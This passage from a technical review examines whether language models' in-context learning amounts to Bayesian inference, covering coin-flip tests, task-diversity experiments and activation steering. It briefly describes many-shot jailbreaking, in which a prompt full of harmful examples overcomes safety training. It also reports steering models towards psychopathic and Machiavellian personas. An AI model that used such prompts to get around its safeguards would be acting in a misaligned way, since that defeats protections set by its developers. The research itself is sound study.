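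A prompt contains jumps between demonstrations that would be improbable in an ordinary document, such as a biography going from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps could count as evidence for the wrong concept. The theorem's distinguishability condition therefore requires that, for every wrong concept, the evidence against it within one demonstration exceed a bound on the misleading evidence from the jump. Longer demonstrations make this condition easier to meet, because the inputs also carry information about the concept.

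The theorem also depends on several other assumptions:

- Each document comes from a single concept, which generates text as a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each.
- The language model matches the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The demonstrations are independent, have the same length and share one concept, which belongs to the family of concepts used in pretraining.
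- The separator between demonstrations, such as a line break, is recognizable and not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Demonstrations begin roughly as text after a separator would begin in pretraining.
- Under the right concept, no prompt has zero probability.

If these assumptions hold, the model's most probable answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities are accurate, or that a few demonstrations are enough. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes several later papers that relax the assumptions.

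Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but not when the training text contained only one concept. The models also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. With 64 demonstrations and the smallest vocabulary, transformers with 29, 85 and 115 million parameters reached accuracies of 60%, 81% and 85%. The two larger models predicted the training text equally well, so their difference in accuracy must come from something outside the theory, which describes only the text distribution.

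Reordering four demonstrations changed the smallest transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. A hidden Markov model is also sensitive to order, so this result doesn't refute the Bayesian account. For the same reason, the order effects that Shen and colleagues measured in LLaMA-7B don't rule out every kind of Bayesian inference.

### What "Bayesian" can mean

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference may be only a claim about the ideal predictor. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove that the predictor with the lowest average loss is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions for all tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. The proof doesn't mention transformers, and its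 result is a fact about the data, so it holds whatever a particular network has learned.

A more ambitious claim is that a trained model's output probabilities are close to this ideal. Researchers can test this wherever they can calculate the ideal, and the result may vary by task.

The strongest claim is that the model represents beliefs, meaning that some internal state encodes the posterior, changes with the evidence and determines the predictions. Outputs that match Bayesian predictions don't establish this. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely beforehand. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A network can compute this exactly by counting heads and flips and applying the formula, without representing any of the possible biases.

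### Small transformers that match exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on tasks with a known posterior and far too many possibilities to memorize. In one task, every sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and the ideal predictor gives each a probability of 1/4, so its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 2 bits. Across 2,000 new mappings, the transformer's entropy differed from the ideal predictor's by 0.003 bits on average.

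Another task uses hidden Markov models with five states. Each sequence begins with a description of the Markov model's probabilities, and the transformer has to track the hidden state. The transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 0.0125 bits on sequences 1.5 times as long, and 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. An MLP of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, was off by about 0.4 bits.

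Two distributions can have equal entropy while favouring different answers, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It averaged 0.027 for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.018 for the hidden Markov models. These figures aren't quite consistent with the KL divergences reported alongside them, which by Pinsker's inequality would limit the distances to about 0.020 and 0.007. The predictions agree closely on either measure, though less closely than the entropy errors suggest.

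The evidence that the networks represent Bayesian beliefs internally is weaker. Removing any single layer from the mapping model increased its error more than tenfold, so the computation is spread across all its layers. But the mapping task only requires ruling out outputs that have already appeared, which a network can do without representing the 20! possible mappings. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function from inputs to outputs.

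In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), the model also has to infer which kind of rule each sequence follows. Half of the sequences use an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of 16 numbers, and the other half add a constant, wrapping around at 16. If the first two pairs fit the same constant, the odds in favour of addition are 15 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping would fit by chance one time in 15. A third matching pair raises the odds to 210 to 1.

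A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to follow these odds fairly well, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and stated the symbols' order at the start. This relabelling doesn't change the ideal predictions, but the error rose to 1.28 bits, and models with up to 316 million parameters also failed. On rules that need no arithmetic, such as mappings that are their own inverse, the small model came within 0.01 bits with either kind of symbol. A transformer can apparently match the posterior only if it learns to compute the likelihoods.

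Dalal and colleagues also gave these tasks to frontier language models. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the purpose-trained transformer. This ratio is only rough, because the researchers could see few of each language model's output probabilities.

### When the number of training tasks grows

Bayesian inference requires a prior, and the obvious candidate is the distribution of tasks in the training data. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) found that transformers sometimes depart from this prior and do better on new tasks as a result.

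The training problems were regressions whose hidden weight vectors all came from a limited set drawn beforehand. The predictor with the lowest training loss averages only those vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the demonstrations. Ridge regression is optimal when the weights can instead be any draw from a Gaussian distribution.

For example, suppose the input has one dimension, the only training weights are 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The demonstrations (1, 2.5) and (2, 5) come from a new task with weight 2.5. The predictor whose prior includes only the training tasks puts almost all its posterior probability on a weight of 3, so for an input of 3 it predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates a weight of 2.38 and predicts 7.1, much closer to the correct 7.5.

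The main experiments used an 8-layer transformer and eight-dimensional inputs. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a predictor whose prior contains only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it approached ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training moved the model towards the predictor limited to the training tasks, but above the threshold it moved the model towards ridge regression, even though a lower training loss was available.

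Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning with respect to the training distribution, though ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior. They also showed that the transformer wasn't just remembering the training tasks imprecisely, since it outperformed a predictor that blurs each training task by the optimal amount.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change by applying Bayes' rule to training itself. They treat a network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor $M$, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor $G$, which allows for all tasks of that type. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds of $M$ over $G$ are

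$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better $M$ predicts the training data, and the last term penalizes its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of 10,000 tasks takes much more space than a formula for ridge regression, so the generalizing predictor starts with an advantage. The evidence for memorizing accumulates during training and may eventually outweigh the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a fixed $\Delta L$, doubling the penalty means the switch needs four times as much training.

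The formula has only three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of small transformers under some training conditions and then predicted the outputs under others. They did this for regression, classification and guessing the contents of an urn. For regression, the predictions explained 97% of the variance on average across network sizes and prompt lengths.

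They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are very many tasks. In the urn experiments, the transformer kept drifting slowly towards memorizing even at high task diversity. If this drift also happens in other settings, the threshold may partly reflect how long Raventós and colleagues trained. However, quadrupling the training time of a smaller model didn't change the threshold.

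### Memorizing and generalizing use different circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) identifies the circuits behind the two strategies. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities.

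A network that generalizes uses an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and estimates probabilities from how often each state came next. This doesn't require memorizing any of the training chains. For example, if the current state is 4 and state 7 followed six of the ten earlier occurrences of state 4, the network gives state 7 a probability of about 60%.

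A memorizing network instead infers which training chain generated its input. Its second attention layer averages information from all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector, and an MLP combines this vector with the current state to look up the memorized probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network switched to that chain's probabilities. Using a linear readout, they also found that the vector encodes the posterior over chains rather than the raw frequencies of pairs.

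This is the best evidence here for a network that represents beliefs. The posterior can be located in the network, and changing it changes the predictions as it should. But the induction head also comes close to a Bayesian predictor without an explicit list of hypotheses, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which mechanism a network uses.

The study also casts doubt on whether complexity fully explains when networks memorize. Networks tended to memorize first if there were fewer than about 94 chains and to generalize first if there were more. Slowing only the generalizing circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network the identity of each sequence's chain, which makes memorizing faster, raised it tenfold. Slower learning doesn't change either strategy's complexity or accuracy, so the threshold must depend partly on which circuit forms first. Gibson and colleagues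 also estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains their networks would never switch to memorizing, because the memorizing circuit can't store that many.

### The martingale test

Nobody can write down the pretraining distribution of an ordinary language model and calculate the ideal predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) avoided this problem in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by testing a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior, as long as the order of the observations carries no information.

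Suppose a coin has landed heads six times and tails twice. With all biases equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads is 7/10. Imagine another flip. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 8/11, and if it lands tails, it falls to 7/11. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{8}{11} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

A coin flip that a model generates from its own predictions provides no information about the coin, so under Bayesian inference it can't change the predicted probability of heads on average. This is the martingale property. If a model starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.8 after generating a head and to 0.6 after generating a tail, its average prediction after the flip is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. The model violates the property because generating its own data raises its probability of heads on average.

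The property is necessary for exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same observations has the same probability. By de Finetti's theorem, predictions for a series of coin flips are exchangeable exactly when they are those of a Bayesian with a prior over the coin's fixed, unknown bias.

Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations, such as coin flips, and had them generate more. They tested whether the average generated value stays the same at later positions, and whether a generated value is as strongly related to more distant values as to the next one. They also measured how much the generated series differ from each other, which shows how uncertain the model is about the coin's bias. This spread should halve when the model is given four times as many flips.

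The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two versions of GPT-3 (listed in the paper at 2.7 and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected under Bayesian inference, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 generated flips, violations became more common. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1, every model shown except GPT-3.5 violated the property, even over a short series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and came closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3.

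Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They expected some violations because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Failures on short series are therefore stronger evidence against Bayesian inference than failures on long ones.

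The test rejects only Bayesian inference that assumes order doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspects that the coin's bias drifts could reasonably expect heads with probability 0.7 on the next flip and 0.74 on the one after. Falck and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing exchangeable data, and the assumption is correct for independent coin flips. But a language model would have to infer from the prompt that the flips are independent.

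### Poor priors or poor updates

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion with open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 didn't make them match the coin exactly. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

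Their own measurements suggest that updating is also a problem. They showed the models 50 flips from a coin with a 75% chance of heads, then 50 from a coin with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't fit the predictions well, so they added a discount factor $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of every earlier flip each time a new one arrives. A flip that happened $k$ steps ago then has weight $\gamma^k$, and over a long series the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum gives the effective number of flips the model remembers:

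| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Effective memory, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. But a model that effectively uses only two of 100 flips discards nearly all the evidence, and a poor prior can't explain that. Discounting older flips would make sense for a learner who expected the coin to change, as it did here, but the best memory length would be much longer than two flips.

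Across the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference to how much the flips helped, and the largest model was often worse than smaller ones.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It showed them up to 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and compared each model's probability of heads with $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with 25%, 50% and 75% heads. But they also frequently moved the probability too far towards 0% or 100%, while small models often stayed too close to 50%.

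A different prior over a fixed bias can't plausibly explain a large overshoot. Suppose a model has seen 75 heads and 25 tails and gives the next flip a 95% probability of heads. The flips it has seen are about six billion times more probable if the bias is 75% than if it is 95%, so the prior would have to favour 95% by an even larger factor.

The researchers prompted the model to predict the next flip, with heads and tails as options, which may explain part of the result. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single answer is always heads. A model trained to give correct answers might therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it had accurate information about the coin's bias. Asking the model directly for the bias would help to distinguish this explanation from a wrong estimate of the bias.

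In another BayesBench task, the models had to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predict that viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predicted ratings. Prompting them to condition on the most likely type sometimes helped. A model can therefore have useful information about a hidden cause without fully using it, whereas a Bayesian predictor would use it automatically.

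### Why the results don't conflict

Agarwal and colleagues trained their small transformers on large numbers of examples of one task, so learning the posterior for that task lowered the training loss. The language models were trained on ordinary text, and independent coin flips are a tiny part of it. People probably made up many of the heads-and-tails sequences in that text or chose them to illustrate a point, so even a perfect predictor of text might not treat a list of heads and tails as independent flips of one coin.

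The studies of language models also measure different things, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. Gupta and colleagues mainly ask whether a model's predictions move towards the data, Falck and colleagues whether the predictions are consistent with one another, and Samanta and colleagues whether each update is the right size.

A learner can satisfy the martingale property even though it forgets almost all its evidence. Suppose its weighted counts are 3 heads and 1 tail, so it predicts heads with probability 0.75. If it halves the old counts before adding each new flip, another head would change its prediction to 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and another tail would change it to 1.5/3 = 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these predictions average $0.75 \times 0.83 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, the same as the current prediction. But the learner's uncertainty stops shrinking once the oldest flips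 have faded. Falck and colleagues' measure of spread would detect this, and the spread did shrink too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

Mistral-7B fits this explanation less well. Its uncertainty shrank at nearly the Bayesian rate in Falck and colleagues' test, but Gupta and colleagues estimate that its predictions draw on about the last three flips. The two tests used different prompts, and only Gupta and colleagues changed the coin's bias halfway through, so the model may discount earlier flips more when the data appear to change. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same prompts.

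### Whether a flexible prior can explain everything

Every language model fits the Bayesian account if the prior is unrestricted. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of that text. The model's predictions are always the correct conditional probabilities of the resulting distribution over texts. One can therefore call any language model, even an untrained one, a perfect Bayesian with this distribution as its prior. That description is true but uninformative, like the description of a prompt as a weight change.

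The dispute over task diversity shows that the Bayesian account can be adjusted to fit contrary results. The transformers in Raventós and colleagues' experiments didn't use the training distribution as their prior, which refuted the simplest version of the account. Wurgaft and colleagues restored it by adding a preference for simple predictors, and they argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

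Their version can be tested, because it fixes the form of the preference and predicts the results of new training conditions. It also predicts that the time until a network starts to memorize grows faster than the number of tasks, which their experiments largely confirmed. The fitted parameters still give the theory some flexibility. For instance, the complexity exponent $\beta$ falls as networks get wider, and the theory doesn't predict by how much.

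Coin flips allow a similar test if one fixes the prior before looking at most of the data. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 70% before any flips and 60% after a single tail. If its prior has the usual Beta form, these two numbers determine the prior, which is equivalent to starting with counts of 4.2 heads and 1.8 tails. After ten flips with two heads, a model with this prior must predict heads with probability $6.2/16$, or about 39%, so an answer of 20% would refute this prior.

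Under any prior over a fixed bias, the order of the flips does not affect the prediction. If the model answers 30% when the two heads come first and 50% when they come last, no such prior can explain its answers, whatever its shape. The remaining Bayesian explanation is that the model's prior allows the bias to change between flips. One can test this by stating in the prompt that the bias is constant and checking whether the order effect disappears, at least in a model that has been shown to use such statements.

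## Activation steering as a change of prior

In the coin-flip experiments, the prompt supplied evidence and pretraining had already fixed the prior. Bigelow and colleagues propose that activation steering changes the prior directly by shifting a concept's log-odds, that demonstrations add evidence for the concept, and that the two effects sum. Their four-parameter formula predicts how a model responds to any combination of steering and demonstrations. It fits the models they tested very well, but it would fit almost as well if steering did not change a prior.

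### Evidence from the demonstrations

The concepts in the main experiments are personas, such as a psychopathic one. Each demonstration asks the model whether it would make a certain statement, then gives the yes-or-no answer that fits the persona. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the persona applies. The log-odds of $c$ after $N$ demonstrations are the prior log-odds plus the evidence from the demonstrations.

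Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers the logarithm of its likelihood by the same amount. All the demonstrations fit the persona and none fit its negation, so the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$. Language models learn from long prompts more slowly than that. Anil and colleagues (2024) studied many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a prompt full of harmful examples to overcome a model's safety training, and found that the gains from further examples shrink according to a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the $n$-th demonstration contribute $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The total is approximately

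$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence. This discount comes from measured learning curves, whereas Bayes' rule alone would weight every independent demonstration equally. It is milder than the fading memory that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips, because here the total evidence still grows without limit.

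The theory also treats the probability of the persona's answer as equal to the probability of the persona. This holds only if a model without the persona never gives that answer. If it gave the answer 10% of the time, the learning curve would start at 10% or more, however small the persona's prior probability.

### Steering along a concept direction

The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model's activation vector $v$ is a sum of concept directions $d_i$, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Suppose the directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the log-odds of concept $c$ are a linear function $w \cdot v + k$, where $w$ points along the direction $d$ of that concept. Adding $m$ times $d$ to the activations changes the log-odds to

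$$w \cdot (v + m d) + k = (w \cdot v + k) + a m, \qquad a = w \cdot d$$

The additional term $am$ doesn't contain $v$, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this shift as a change of prior.

The theory's most important assumption, which is separate from Bayes' rule, is that the concept has the same single direction in every context, the log-odds are linear in the activations, and the vector the experimenter adds points in the concept's direction. In practice that vector is the difference between two average activations (contrastive activation addition), so Bigelow and colleagues fit $a$ to the data instead of calculating it.

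Putting the two parts together gives the full model, in which $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no demonstrations:

$$\text{log-odds} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

(One intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but it conflicts with this final version.) The persona becomes more probable than its negation when the log-odds pass zero, at

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{a m + b}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

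Suppose $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, $\sqrt{N}$ has to reach 4, so the crossover is at 16 demonstrations. Steering with $m = 1$ lowers it to 9, and steering in the opposite direction with $m = -1$ raises it to 25. The probabilities of the persona's answer are:

| Demonstrations | $m = -1$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
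| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The same amount of steering adds 3 percentage points with no demonstrations and 23 points with 16. A small change in either the prompt or the steering can therefore have a large effect near the crossover, which is why Bigelow and colleagues consider this sensitivity relevant to AI safety.

### Tests on personas

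Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, and 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four parameters to these averages separately for each persona and model. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the missing averages from the rest.

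| Model | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The learning curves have the predicted S-shape when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and steering moves them left or right. Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98, although it adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. Another task, learning swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences about finance, took many more demonstrations than the personas did and gave a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

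These correlations are an easier test of the formula than they appear to be. The held-out strengths usually lie between strengths used for fitting, so predicting them is mostly interpolation. Bigelow and colleagues never held out a prompt length or a whole persona. Many of the probabilities are also near 1, where any S-shaped formula does well. Predicting the crossover points is harder, because they depend on the steep part of each curve. A stricter test would be to add an interaction term between steering and demonstrations and check whether it improves the predictions.

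The formula also works only within a limited range of steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Under the formula, with the example's parameters, the persona's answer should be 99.8% probable at $m = 10$ with no demonstrations. In the experiments, strong steering instead pushed the probability towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. Steering also typically worked at only one or a few layers, and Bigelow and colleagues chose the most effective one for each model. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The evidence therefore covers only moderate steering at the most effective layer, in models that respond to it.

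The results for narcissism also don't fit the theory easily. It needed more demonstrations than the other personas and responded less to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its demonstrations provide weaker evidence, but in their formula this would reduce $\gamma$ and leave the steering term $am$ unchanged. A possible explanation is that the steering vector comes from the same kind of question, so a weak signal in the data would also produce a poor vector.

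Bigelow and colleagues also computed vectors from prompts with several demonstrations. A single additional demonstration sharply reduced the vectors' similarity to the usual ones, although both would point the same way if demonstrations moved the activations along the concept's direction. At equal length, the new vectors also had weaker effects. The researchers have no explanation for this.

### A new prior or a fixed piece of evidence

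A shift of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example, this could come from raising the prior probability of the persona from 1.8% to 4.7%, or from keeping the prior fixed and adding one piece of evidence that is 2.7 times as probable under the persona. Bayes' rule adds the prior and the evidence in log-odds, so both changes give the same probabilities for every number of demonstrations, and no experiment of this kind can tell them apart.

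The theory does rule out some other possibilities, such as that steering has the same effect as adding demonstrations to the prompt. In the example, one extra demonstration raises the log-odds by 1 if the prompt was empty, but by only $\sqrt{17} - \sqrt{16} \approx 0.12$ if it already contained 16. According to the formula, steering with $m = 1$ raises them by 1 in both cases. The testable claims are that the effects of steering and demonstrations add up on the log-odds scale and that the effect of steering doesn't depend on the input.

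Bigelow and colleagues' data support the first claim within the range they studied. They provide much less evidence about the second, because the formula describes averages over 100 prompts. Suppose two prompts both start at 50%, and steering leaves one unchanged but raises the other to 90%. Their average rises to 70%, as it would if steering had shifted both by 0.85 in log-odds. Measuring the shift separately for each prompt would distinguish these cases. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than individual responses, and compare this to groups of people who behave optimally on average while individuals don't.

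*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) provides data for a rough check of additivity, though the data were collected for another purpose. It reports how often four models followed formatting instructions, with and without the instruction in the prompt, and with and without a fixed vector at one layer. In Phi-3-mini, the vector alone barely changed accuracy, from 11.9% to 11.6%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the same kind of vector raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9%, a shift of 0.35 in log-odds. In Mistral-7B, the shift was larger without the instruction (1.17) than with it (0.76).

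The theory requires these shifts to be constant, and they aren't. But this is weak evidence against the theory, because the percentages combine many different instructions. The models also chose their most probable token every time, so a shift too small to change that choice would go undetected.

### Curved representations

Some of the same researchers have since found cases where the linearity assumption fails. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. The activations for different means lay along a curve.

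A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. For example, if the activations for means of 300, 500 and 700 were at $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the steering vector from 300 to 700 would be $(2, 0)$. Adding half of it to the first point gives $(0, 0)$, far from the activations for 500. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

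*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the seven answers form a loop. Moving an activation around the loop shifted the predictions from one day to the next in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. For questions about ages, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's natural output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

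A persona that is either present or absent doesn't require such a curve. Even if there is one, a short stretch of it is nearly straight, which could explain why Bigelow and colleagues' formula holds for moderate steering and fails for strong steering. With more than two hypotheses, the right direction may depend on what the model currently predicts. If it does, a fixed vector can't produce the same shift for every input, and the argument for treating steering as a change of prior no longer applies.

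### Prompts act on some tokens more than others

If steering and prompting both change the probability of a concept, they might have similar effects on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this by instructing models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and recording the activations on each token of the response. They then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted these activations from the first set, which gives the exact change that the instruction makes at each token. A single steering vector can replace the instruction only if this change has the same direction and size at every token.

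In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same pattern for other traits and models, so they trained a replacement whose strength at each token depends on that token's activations. The scores below show how strongly, on average, responses expressed three undesirable traits when the responses were as coherent as those to the prompt.

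| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helps a lot when steering is limited to one layer, as it was in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. With steering at all layers, fixed vectors do about as well, apparently because later layers redistribute the effect among the tokens. When a single vector is added at one layer, the activations there become less like those of a prompted model than they were with no steering, but the activations in later layers become more like them.

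The formula describes the probability of one answer token and doesn't cover activations elsewhere, so this finding doesn't refute it. Heyman and Vandeputte present their finding as complementary to the formula. But the finding does show that adding the same vector everywhere can have different effects in different places, and that a steered model can behave like a prompted one while its activations are quite different.

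*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for a single attention head, a fixed vector can match a prompt exactly under much narrower conditions. Suppose an existing token has an unnormalized attention weight of 1 and a value of 2, and an added prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Steering can reproduce the combined effect of both tokens by giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of $(1 \times 2 + 3 \times 6)/4 = 5$. This requires some direction that changes the token's key, and so its weight, without changing its value.

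The match holds only for certain queries. If a later token's query gave the two original tokens weights of 3 and 1, the combined value would have to be 3 instead of 5. Longer prompts add more such constraints and generally made the match less accurate in Zhu and Zhu's measurements. The theorem is an existence result about one head, so it doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors imitate prompts.

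The same paper also reports that, across four models and five tasks, steering only a short stretch of tokens from the last prompt token onwards, sometimes just one, often kept much of the behavioural effect and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Brief steering can therefore affect later tokens as a prompt does, through the earlier text and activations they attend to.

### Vectors from surprising sentences

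Structural priming is another way to compare the two methods, because larger models adapt more to a sentence such as "gave a book to the judge" when the verb rarely takes that form. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a steering vector reproduces this effect. They built prompts from sentences with the same verb and form, averaged the activations at the point where the model chooses the next form, and added this average to the activations for a new sentence with no prompt. They show results for Llama-2-13B and found the same pattern in two Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

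From layer 15 onwards, the vectors produced ordinary priming for all 22 verbs, but the effect of surprise was reversed. Vectors from verbs that usually take the "to" form pushed the model more strongly towards that form than vectors from verbs that rarely take it. Each verb and form had its own vector, so the surprising combinations could have produced the larger shifts.

The vectors do seem to contain the information needed for the correct effect. Zhou and colleagues found a direction that encodes the difference between the expected and observed forms, and editing the vectors along it changed the model's preferences much as an error-driven update would. They took their vectors from only one position in the sentence and caution that other ways of extracting them might produce the effect without editing.

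The result is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' distinction between steering and evidence, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace demonstrations with a steering vector. It also points to a simplification in the formula. The evidence term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ depends only on the number of demonstrations, so a surprising answer counts as much as a predictable one.

### Broad and narrow targets

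The results of comparing prompting with steering depend on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets at three levels of specificity. In one example, the broad target is to write more redundantly, the intermediate one is to restate each point in other words, and the narrow one is to include the characters "(i.e.,".

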